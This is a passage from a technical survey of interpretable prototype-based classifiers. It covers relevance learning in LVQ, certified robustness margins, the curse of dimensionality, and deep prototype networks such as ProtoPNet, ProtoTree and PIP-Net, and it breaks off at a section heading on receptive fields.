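The main objection to relevance values is that the same classifier can have many different sets of them. Suppose measurements 1 and 2 are always equal and have nothing to do with the class, while measurement 3 determines it. Maps with weights (0,0,1) and (5,−5,1) then give the same output for every patient, because the second map's first two terms cancel. After scaling, the relevances are 0, 0 and 1 for the first map but 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for the second, so in the second map the two useless measurements appear to account for 98% of the decision.

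Strickert and Seifert (2012) raised this problem for linear maps in general. Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, explain that it arises whenever measurements are strongly correlated or very numerous, and that the random starting values of Ω then largely determine which relevances are high. The 1,000 runs of the adrenal study only partly address the problem. Biehl and colleagues varied the selection of patients but started every run from the same matrix, so the runs can't show what a different start would have produced.

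Strickert, Hammer and colleagues (2013) proposed a correction in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures*. It selects the map with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give the same outputs on the data. This turns (5,−5,1) into (0,0,1). According to Schulz and colleagues, the drawback is that correlated measurements then share their relevance. If the data contain ten copies of a decisive measurement, each gets a tenth of the weight and looks unimportant.

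Schulz and colleagues therefore report an interval for each measurement, extending a method that Frénay and colleagues published for linear maps in 2014. They find the lowest and highest weight that each measurement takes among the equivalent maps with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights.

| Measurement | Smallest squared weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive, no substitute | 1 | 1 to 1 |
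| Decisive, with one exact copy | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 to 0 |

An interval from 0 to 1 means that the classifier could rely on this measurement or do without it. Real measurements are rarely exact copies of each other, so the user must decide how close two maps must be to count as equivalent, and the intervals depend on that choice. The method also favours a single measurement over two that together carry the same information.

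These corrections compare different descriptions of one classifier, but two classifiers that work differently can also be equally accurate. Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, trained matrix relevance LVQ on 30 features of cells from 569 breast tumours. Nearly all the weight fell on one direction in the input space. They then removed that direction and trained a second classifier on what was left. It was practically as accurate as the first, although its two most important features had looked irrelevant in the first. A single feature that had played a minor role in the first two classifiers dominated a third.

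When one classifier has several sets of relevances, a high relevance may be unfaithful, because the measurement may not have affected any of the classifier's answers. When several classifiers do equally well, each set of relevances can be faithful to its own classifier and still mislead a physician who wants to know which measurements carry information about the disease. Lövdal and Biehl suggest examining the relevances of all the accurate classifiers in the sequence. In the breast cancer data, two features were relevant in all of the first four classifiers, and five features were relevant in none of them.

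Other researchers have changed the training or simplified its result. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, added a penalty because training tends to discard too many directions. Brinkrolf and Hammer (2020), in *Sparse Metric Learning in Prototype-based Classification*, look for a description with few relevant features that leaves the classifier's map unchanged. The plain diagonal is still used in *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025), which defines a feature's relevance as its diagonal entry.

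### Certified margins

The nearest-prototype rule also allows a guarantee about how far an input can change before its class does. Let r₊ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of its assigned class, and r₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. (These are plain distances, not squared ones.) If the input moves by ε, the first distance grows to at most r₊ + ε and the second shrinks to at least r₋ − ε. The class therefore can't change as long as

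ε < (r₋ − r₊) / 2.

Saralajew and colleagues used this kind of margin in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020) to certify that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, even one that an attacker designs to cause an error. The certificate requires only two distances, which the classifier has already computed. If those distances are 4 and 5, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer.

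The exact limit is often larger than the simple bound. With ordinary distance and two prototypes, the boundary is the plane halfway between them, and the input's distance from it is (r₋² − r₊²) / (2D), where D is the distance between the prototypes. If the prototypes are 9 apart, the input lies on the line between them and the exact limit is 0.5, the same as the simple bound. If they are 3 apart, it is 1.5. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives methods for computing the exact limit, and lower bounds that take less computation, for several ways of measuring the change, including LPIPS, which is designed to follow human judgements of how different two images look.

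The simple bound also works with a learned distance if we take the square root of d. Because the diagonal of Λ adds up to 1, Ω never lengthens the difference between two inputs, so a change of size ε in the measurements moves the input by at most ε in the learned distance. In a test like the one for adrenal tumours, a margin of 0.5 would mean that measurement errors can't change the class if the square root of their summed squares is below half a standard deviation. The diagnosis could still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that errors this small won't change the classifier's answer.

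## Why local units moved into a learned space

The adrenal tumour classifier compared patients on at most 32 steroids. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An RBF network or LVQ classifier that works directly on those values needs very many units and training examples, and its distances have little to do with what the photographs show. Researchers call these difficulties the "curse of dimensionality", a name that goes back to Richard Bellman in 1961. The usual remedy is to put the centres in a latent space computed by a deep network.

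### Too many regions, too few examples

Suppose each local unit covers one cell of a grid that divides every measurement into ten intervals. Two measurements then require 100 units, ten measurements require ten billion, and the 32 steroids would require 10³². Evenly spaced centres, one of the options Broomhead and Lowe suggested, are therefore practical only for a few inputs.

Placing centres only where there are data, as k-means does, avoids empty cells, but each occupied region still needs examples. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) gives a rule for one common family of local methods. If a problem with one input needs n examples to reach a certain error, a problem with d inputs needs on the order of n^((4+d)/5). For example, if one input requires 100 examples, ten inputs require about 400,000.

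### Distances that barely differ

Distances between points also become more alike, relative to their size, as measurements are added. If two random points have independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, but the standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.24.

| Coordinates | Typical distance | Standard deviation as a share of it |
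|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 40.8 | 0.6% |

No width works well for a Gaussian unit in the last row. With a width of 1, its response at the typical distance is about 10⁻³⁶². With a width of 40.8, its response is 0.610 for an input one standard deviation closer than average and 0.603 for an input one standard deviation further away, so it hardly distinguishes them.

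Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999). If the variance of the distances, divided by their squared average, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, the farthest data point ends up almost as close as the nearest. More exactly, for any ε above zero, the probability that the farthest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the nearest approaches 1. In their simulation with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, about ten times as far in 10 dimensions and four times as far in 20.

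Beyer and colleagues also tried data in which every coordinate was correlated with every other, and the contrast vanished almost as fast as with independent coordinates. It survived when the points lay on a two-dimensional plane inside the larger space, however many coordinates described them. It also survives when the data form tight clusters and the new input falls inside one of them.

A classifier needs only that last condition, so concentration doesn't rule out nearest-prototype methods. But if an input belongs to no cluster, choosing the nearest cluster means as little as choosing the nearest point.

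### Functions that change often

Bengio and colleagues argue from the function to be learned, not from the distances. They consider RBF networks that classify by the sign of the output and whose units are Gaussians of equal width centred on training examples.

Along any straight line, each Gaussian contributes a single bump, which can push the total across zero and back. A sum of k Gaussians therefore crosses zero at most 2k times. If the correct class alternates 1,000 times along some line, the network needs at least 500 units, and so at least 500 training examples, even if the alternation follows a simple pattern.

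A second result concerns parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of d bits contains an even number of ones. Bengio and colleagues proved that a network of Gaussian units centred on the bit strings needs at least 2^(d−1) units to solve it. With two bits, parity is the XOR problem and the minimum is two units, the number in Broomhead and Lowe's network. Ten bits require at least 512 units, and 30 bits require more than 500 million.

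The result depends on where the centres may lie. If they can lie anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough, or 31 for 30 bits. A centre with the same value in every position, such as (0.3, 0.3, …, 0.3), is equally far from all strings with the same number of ones. Parity depends only on that number, so the network needs only one unit for each possible count. But nearly all of these centres match no possible input, and the network computes its answer by adding and subtracting the responses of heavily overlapping units, so a person can no longer read it as a list of typical cases.

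Bengio and colleagues point out that parity and a sine wave, despite their many changes, have very short descriptions as computer programs. A method that prefers short programs could therefore learn them from few examples. A local method can't, because it assumes only that nearby inputs have similar answers. Bengio and colleagues also note that parity extends to a smooth function of continuous inputs, in answer to the objection that nobody needs to learn it.

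### Units that share the work

The alternative is a distributed code, in which the pattern of activity across many units identifies a region. Twenty units that each divide the space with a flat boundary can distinguish up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) regions if the space has at least 20 dimensions, while twenty prototypes with a nearest-prototype rule distinguish 20. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods that learn features from data, attributes the gain to reuse. In a local code, each region has its own parameters, which only nearby examples can improve. A unit that detects curved beaks in a distributed code can learn from both hawks and parrots, even though photographs of the two are far apart.

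The count of regions somewhat overstates the advantage of a distributed code. Twenty units don't have enough parameters to give a million regions unrelated answers, so the code helps only if the regions have something in common. Local units can also be combined into a distributed code. *Representation Learning* points out that applying the same clustering to different parts of an image produces one, since a few kinds of patch can combine in very many ways. In a distributed code, a single unit no longer corresponds to a single region.

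Local units need many parameters to classify photographs when each unit has its own. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that LVQ with one prototype for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 150 million parameters (150,528 values times 1,000). ResNet-50, a widely used deep classifier, has 26 million. Even with the larger number, LVQ stores only one picture per class, which would have to cover every pose, background and lighting.

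### How much of the space real data fill

The usual reply to these arguments is that real data occupy only a small part of the input space. Random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture, and real pictures may vary in relatively few ways. Bengio and colleagues concede that if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface is what matters.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional sheet and about eight times as many in three dimensions, so the dimension can be estimated from how fast the number of neighbours grows. They got 26 to 43 for ImageNet and 7 to 13 for MNIST,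 a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. As a check, they produced pictures of dogs with an image generator, letting only ten of its input numbers vary, and the estimate settled around ten.

Deep networks trained to distinguish two dog breeds in generated pictures needed more examples when the pictures' intrinsic dimension was raised. Enlarging the pictures had little effect on how many examples the networks needed.

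This weakens the case against local units but doesn't remove it. Pope and colleagues cite results showing that the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between classes can still grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, and a grid with ten cells per axis in 26 dimensions has 10²⁶ cells. The estimates also assume that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that whether natural images lie near such a surface at all is controversial.

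Pixel distance can fail to reflect how far apart images are, even when they differ only in the position of one object. Suppose the object is a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, so the new image is √40, or about 6.3, from the original. Moving it by ten pixels gives the same distance. A completely black image is closer to the original, at √20, or about 4.5.

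### Measuring distance after a deep network

If a deep network first maps the shifted strokes to nearby points, a local unit can respond to all of them. *Representation Learning* recommends this combination, and notes that learning the space beforehand amounts to learning the measure of similarity. There is also some evidence that such spaces have lower intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the intrinsic dimension of a network's features falls in its late layers.

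LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters, already had this design, and Saralajew and colleagues call it the first deep prototype network. Its inner layers turn an image into 84 numbers. For each class, an output unit then computes the squared distance between these numbers and a stored vector, and the network picks the class with the smallest distance. At least at first, the designers chose the stored vectors by hand rather than learning them. They used 7 by 12 drawings of the characters, with every pixel set to +1 or −1, so a person could recognise the character in each one.

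Fixing the centres also prevented a failure that is possible only in a learned space. If training only rewards a small distance to the correct centre, and both the centres and the space can change, the easiest solution is to move all the centres to one point and map every image there. Every distance is then zero, and the network ignores its input. When the centres are learned, training must include something that rules this out.

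### Prototypes that a decoder can draw

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) learned the prototypes and the space together. Their network contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder rebuilds it. For the MNIST digits, the encoder turns 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers. The next layer computes the squared distances from this vector to 15 prototypes, and a matrix of learned weights converts these distances into a logit for each digit.

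Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂.

E is the classification error, and R is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype. For the digits, all three λ were 0.05.

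R₁ and R₂ look alike but prevent different failures. Suppose the encoded images lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line and there are two prototypes.

| Prototypes | R₁ | R₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 36.25 | 36.25 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 9.75 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |

R₁ alone would allow two prototypes in the same cluster, and R₂ spreads them out. When the two terms are weighted equally, minimizing their sum puts each prototype near a real image but not on it, so the claim that the two are identical holds only approximately.

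Li and colleagues removed these terms in a second experiment, on pictures of cars seen from 11 angles. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes didn't look like real cars. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled one another, and the set didn't cover the full range of views.

The prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.24% when an ordinary layer replaced the prototypes and 99.23% when the decoder was also removed. On the cars it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it reached 89.95%, within the range of ordinary networks of similar size.

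Saralajew and colleagues later trained classifiers on the same digits, and a comparison with them gives some idea of what the learned space contributed. One of these classifiers uses a tangent distance, which is the distance from an input to a learned flat surface through each prototype rather than to the prototype itself, so variation along that surface does not increase the distance.

| Classifier | Space | Prototypes or centres | Accuracy |
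|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized LVQ | Pixels | 20 | 80.5% |
| RBF network | Pixels | 20 | 92.2% |
| Components with tangent distance | Pixels | 20 | 95.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Latent | 15 | 99.22% |

The training procedures differed, so not all of the gap is due to the space. The third row also shows that a better distance can recover much of the loss without a deep network.

The decoder mattered because a prototype in latent space is only 40 unnamed numbers. The decoder turns them into a picture, and because it is continuous, the picture for a prototype close to an encoded image should look much like that image. On the training digits, the average squared reconstruction error was 4.22 per image, which corresponds to an error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. R also discourages the collapse that was a risk for LeNet-5, since no decoder can rebuild different images from a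 single point.

But the classifier compares the 40 numbers, not the picture. The decoder translates those numbers into a picture separately, and can lose or blur something. All the decoded cars had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues inferred that the network had learned colour was unimportant for judging the angle. However, a prototype in the middle of a group of differently coloured cars might decode to an average colour even if colour still affected the distances.

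The picture of a prototype also isn't enough to tell how it affects the decision. One of the 15 looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for the digit 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Since the network multiplies weights by distances, being far from this prototype lowers an image's scores for 7 and 8 more than its score for 2. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the prototype resembles a 7 without its tail and an 8 with two of its ends joined. But a user who saw only the picture would expect it to count mainly towards 2.

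ProtoPNet later replaced the decoder with projection onto real training examples, which determines which example to show but leaves the distance just as hard to interpret. In matrix relevance LVQ, a person can trace the distance between two patients to particular steroids, but the network of Li and colleagues computes the distance after four nonlinear layers, and no table of relevances explains why two digits ended up close together.

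Putting a deep network in front of the prototypes also limits certified margins to movements in latent space, as Saralajew and colleagues note. A guarantee about pixels would require, in addition to the margin, a bound on how much the encoder can magnify a small change in the image.

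## Networks that compare image patches with stored examples

ProtoPNet has no decoder because, according to Chen and colleagues, the decoder of Li and colleagues fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet's prototypes also stand for parts of an image rather than whole images.

Most experiments with these networks use CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It includes each bird's outline, bounding box and part locations, so researchers can check which part of the bird a prototype matches (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). ProtoPNet learns from species labels alone, although Chen and colleagues used the bounding boxes to crop the photographs.

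### From photograph to class score

A photograph first passes through the backbone, the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and then through two small extra layers. The result is a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors, one for each position in the photograph. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 coordinates between 0 and 1.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total, each as long as a latent vector. It computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every position, which makes 98,000 distances per photograph, and turns each one into a similarity score:

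s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The table uses ε = 0.0001.

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The score falls to half its maximum at a distance of 0.1, so the unit is local, with a much narrower peak than a Gaussian with a width of 1. With this ε, the red-bellied woodpecker's scores of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. So the wing is three times as far from its prototype as the head is from its own, although the wing's score is only a third lower.

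For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the result doesn't depend on where in the photograph the best match lies or how many other positions match nearly as well. A linear layer without a bias then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species.

### How training shapes the latent space

Chen and colleagues first fix the linear layer. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Gradient descent then adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise

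L = E + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep,

where E is the classification error. To get the clustering loss, Clst, take the smallest squared distance between any of a photograph's 49 vectors and any prototype of its own species, and average this over the training photographs. The separation loss, Sep, uses the prototypes of all the other species and has a minus sign. If a photograph's best match is at a squared distance of 0.2 for its own species and 0.5 for any other, it adds 0.2 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Training reduces the loss by shrinking the 0.2 and increasing the 0.5.

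The weights of −0.5, like the separation loss, discourage prototypes for features that several species share. If a patch in a photograph of a sparrow is close to a warbler prototype, the match lowers the sparrow's logit, which raises the classification error.

Clst resembles R₂, the term in Li and colleagues' network that pulled each image towards its nearest prototype. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R₁, the term that pulled each prototype towards an image. A prototype can therefore end up far from every real patch if it is never the best match for any photograph of its species, because Clst then doesn't pull on it.

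After projection, Chen and colleagues refit the linear layer while keeping everything else fixed. They penalise the absolute size of the weights linking each prototype to species other than its own, which brings most of them close to zero. They do this to avoid explanations like "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a warbler". Because only the linear layer changes, the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution.

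### Projection and its theorem

Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from a photograph of the same species. The prototype is then identical to the vector that the backbone computes at a known position in that photograph. Refitting the linear layer preserves this match because the backbone no longer changes. If training adjusted the backbone again, the same photograph would produce a different vector, and the prototypes would need a new projection.

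Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the damage for a photograph that the network classified correctly beforehand. Let b be a prototype before projection, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the photograph's nearest latent vector to b. The theorem requires some number δ between 0 and 1 for which all of the following hold:

- z is also the photograph's nearest vector to a.
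- For each prototype of the correct species, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- For each prototype of another species, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for every other.

The logit of the correct species then falls by at most

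Δ = m log((1+δ)(2−δ)),

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the correct species led by at least 2Δ before projection, the answer stays the same.

These conditions are demanding. With ten prototypes per species and δ = 0.1, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 4.9% of its distance from the photograph's nearest vector, and the required lead is 14.7. A lead that large makes the softmax probability of the correct species about 2.5 million times that of the runner-up. The bound is also loose. With a very small δ, the prototypes of the correct species can hardly move, yet the required lead stays above 13.8. The network also doesn't meet the last condition when projection first takes place, because the weights for other species are then −0.5, not 0.

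The theorem makes it plausible that small movements do little harm, but how far a particular network's prototypes move has to be measured. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) measured this for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Its prototypes were on average 0.002 from the nearest real patch, and projecting them onto those patches changed the accuracy on CUB-200-2011 from 82.192% to 82.199%.

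Projection can reduce accuracy, and ProtoPFormer, another prototype network, omits it for that reason. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, suspect that accuracy fell because ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any real patch. They argue that a prototype without projection is an arbitrary vector with no clear meaning, and that showing the nearest patch doesn't help, because that patch can be any distance away. They accept one alternative, from a network called ProtoConcept, which represents each prototype by all the training patches inside a ball around it. This shows a region instead of a single example, which is arguably a better picture of what a local unit responds to.

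### The patch on display

Projection gives each prototype a source photograph. To show which part of the photograph the prototype represents, Chen and colleagues enlarge the similarity map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel in the top 5% of scores. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, while one cell of the grid covers 1,024. A percentile threshold produces a box even when every score on the map is low, so the box doesn't show that the match is good. The method also assumes that the pixels in the box produced the score. Later researchers tested this assumption.

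### Accuracy on the bird photographs

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers that had the same backbones and training photographs. The table gives the accuracy on cropped photographs from CUB-200-2011.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
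| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and they raised it with the two oldest backbones. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a full explanation then covers 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, single networks reached 72.7% to 75.7%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are hard to compare with later ones because the backbones improved too. In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) retrained ProtoPNet on uncropped photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 70.3% to 75.4% across six backbones trained on ImageNet, and was 81.1% with a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

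### Fewer prototypes and shared ones

A list of 2,000 prototypes is too long to read. ProtoTree needs about 200 because its prototypes don't belong to particular species. Each node of the tree contains one prototype and computes its similarity to the nearest image patch as exp(−d), where d is the distance between them. The node sends that share of the image to the right and the rest to the left. If the similarity is 0.9 at the first node and 0.2 at the next, the share that goes right and then left is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 72%. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the tree averages these probabilities, weighting each leaf by the share that reaches it.

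Every leaf contributes to the prediction, but Nauta and colleagues found that the leaf with the largest share gave the same answer as the whole tree for 99.9% of test images. A user can therefore follow a single path of at most nine prototypes. But a left turn means only that no patch was close to the prototype, so there is no match to show. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that such a path could identify a sparrow by the absence of red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other species also lack.

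Their own network, ProtoPool, shares prototypes between species without using absence as evidence. It has a pool of 202 prototypes and up to ten slots per species. Each slot starts with equal probability on every prototype in the pool, and training gradually concentrates the probability on one. Two warbler species with yellow feathers can then share a prototype for them, which ProtoPNet's separation loss would discourage. With the same backbone and about the same number of prototypes, ProtoPool reached 85.5% accuracy on CUB-200-2011, while ProtoTree reached 82.2%.

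Rymarczyk and colleagues also changed the score in ProtoPool. They subtract a prototype's average score over all positions from its highest score, so that a prototype for blue sky, for example, gains little from a photograph that is mostly sky. In one of their examples, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which gives 5.58. The score therefore no longer depends only on the closest patch. If two photographs have best patches that score 6 but averages of 0.5 and 3, their final scores are 5.5 and 3, and a box around the best patch can't explain the difference.

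### Directions in place of distances

Other designs changed the comparison itself. In Deformable ProtoPNet, a prototype has four or nine parts that can shift position to follow a bird's pose. Donnelly and colleagues also scale the latent vectors and prototypes to a fixed length and compare them by the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors of length 1,

d² = 2 − 2 cos(angle),

so the largest cosine and the smallest distance pick out the same match. But scaling discards the original length. The vectors (2,2) and (200,200) become identical, and the unscaled vectors that match a prototype fill a cone, not a ball.

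With four parts per prototype, letting the parts move changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.4 points across seven backbones. Projection places all the parts of a prototype on one training photograph, but a part can land between grid positions, where the network blends neighbouring vectors. Such a part comes from a real photograph, but the backbone did not compute its vector directly. Donnelly and colleagues also observed that some parts matched image regions with a different meaning.

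ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, uses a vision transformer backbone, which cuts the photograph into square patches and computes a vector for each. Its prototypes also have several parts. The network matches the part and patch with the highest cosine, sets both aside, and repeats with nearby patches until every part has a match. These matches may not give the highest possible sum of cosines. Suppose one part has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two patches, and another part has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same patches. The network takes the 0.9 first and must then take the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing would give 1.65. ProtoViT can also drop parts it doesn't need, and it keeps projection.

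In *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's squared distance implicitly assumes Gaussian clusters, an assumption that suits complex data poorly, and that nothing stops its prototypes from overlapping in meaning. Their network, TesNet, trains the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to one another and scores a patch by its dot product with the prototype instead of its squared distance.

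A dot product grows with the length of the patch's vector. If the prototype is (1,0), an identical patch scores 1, but a patch at (5,5) scores 5 even though it points 45 degrees away. The unit therefore responds to a half-space, as ordinary units in most networks do. Projection is also biased toward long vectors, because Wang and colleagues replace each prototype with the patch that has the largest dot product. If both patches came from training photographs of the right class, projection would replace the prototype with (5,5) instead of the exact match.

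In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues treat each output channel of the backbone as a prototype. The network stores no prototype vectors and computes no distances. At each position, a softmax across the channels produces similarity scores that add up to 1. The network then takes each channel's highest score across the image and multiplies it by non-negative weights, most of which are zero.

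To give the channels consistent meanings, PIP-Net first trains without labels on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. The loss for a patch is −log(u · v), where u and v are the channel values from the two copies. If both copies give (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69 even though the values match. It reaches zero only if all the weight is on the same channel in both copies. A second loss penalizes channels that are inactive throughout a batch, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to one channel. With a ConvNeXt backbone, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 with 495 prototypes. In a typical photograph, about four of these were present and relevant to the predicted species.

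The last column of the table gives the shape of the region in latent space where a patch gets a high score.

| Design | Similarity | Projection | Final step | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | log((d²+1)/(d²+ε)) | Nearest patch of the same class | Linear layer, penalty on weights for other classes | Ball |
| ProtoTree | exp(−d) | Nearest patch of any class, once after training | Decision tree | Ball |
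| ProtoPool | ProtoPNet's score, maximum minus average | Nearest patch of any class that uses the prototype | Linear layer over slots | Ball, adjusted for the rest of the image |
| TesNet | Dot product | Patch of the same class with the largest dot product | Linear layer, same penalty as ProtoPNet | Half-space |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Cosine, movable parts | Blended positions in one photograph | Linear layer, same penalty as ProtoPNet | Cone |
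| PIP-Net | Softmax over channels | None | Linear layer, no negative weights | Unbounded |
| ProtoViT | Sum of cosines over parts | Nearest patches | Linear layer, same penalty as ProtoPNet | One cone per part |

### Which of these networks are RBF networks

ProtoPNet's logit for class k can be written as

f_k = Σ_j w_jk φ(d_j),

where d_j is the distance from prototype j to the nearest of the photograph's 49 vectors and φ is the similarity function. This is the formula of an RBF network without a bias. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the same is true of most deep prototype networks. Of the 13 earlier designs they compare, they list an RBF similarity for eight. The count is somewhat generous, since it includes ProtoTree, which has no linear layer, and ProtoPool, whose score depends on the whole photograph.

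Like an RBF network far from every centre, ProtoPNet therefore has low confidence when all of an image's patches are far from every prototype. But one patch close to a prototype is enough to produce a high score, and any of the 49 patches in an unfamiliar photograph could be that close. ProtoPNet also has free output weights, as RBF networks do, so a distant prototype can outweigh the closest one.

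Saralajew and colleagues observe that recent designs, including PIP-Net, omit projection and use dot products instead of distances. The prototype is then implicitly a set of filter weights in the backbone, which define a direction rather than a point. Schlinge and colleagues call such prototypes indirect, unlike the explicit vectors of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. PIP-Net's softmax has much the same effect as normalising the responses of RBF units. A channel's score depends on its lead over the other channels, and the region where it leads can extend without limit.

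The scores at each position also have to add up to 1, so even a patch unlike anything in the training data must activate some channel. PIP-Net can still return class scores near zero for an unfamiliar photograph, but only if the active channels have little or no weight for any class. In the ConvNeXt version trained on birds, 273 of the 768 channels have no weight for any class.

PIP-Net has no stored vector, so the claim of identity no longer applies in its original form. Nauta and colleagues illustrate each channel with the ten training patches that activate it most, and none of these is the prototype. Chen and colleagues had objected to explaining ordinary networks this way because examples chosen after training play no part in the computation. PIP-Net's linear layer does use each channel's value directly, but users have to infer from the ten patches what else might activate the channel.

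## Whether the highlighted patch is what the network used

ProtoPNet computes a similarity score by comparing a prototype with a latent vector derived from the photograph. When it draws a box around a bird's head, users will assume that the pixels inside the box produced the score. The box is accurate only if the latent vector depends mainly on those pixels, and in most prototype networks the vector can depend on nearly all of the photograph.

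### How one position comes to depend on the whole photograph

In research on image networks, the receptive field of a latent vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. (Hindupur and colleagues use the term for the inputs that activate a unit.) A convolutional layer computes the vector at each position from a small window of the layer below, usually 3 by 3 positions. Two such layers stacked together cover a 5 by 5 window. Pooling layers merge neighbouring positions, which doubles the distance between positions in the photograph, so each later layer reaches twice as far.

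In VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, these steps make each position in the final 7 by 7 grid depend on a square of 212 by 212 pixels, in a photograph of 224 by 224. The position's own grid cell covers only 32 by 32 pixels. Since part of the square usually falls outside the photograph, a position depends on 52.5% of the pixels on average. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated these averages exactly in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, and got 70.4% for VGG-19 and 100% for most of the backbones that earlier prototype networks used.

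In a vision transformer, each patch's receptive field covers 100% of the image after a single block. Self-attention updates each patch's vector by adding a weighted sum of vectors from all the patches, so the vector at the beak's position can carry information about the tail.

A receptive field shows only which pixels could matter. Many of them may have almost no effect, so we have to measure how misleading the box is.

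### How enlarging the map misplaces the box

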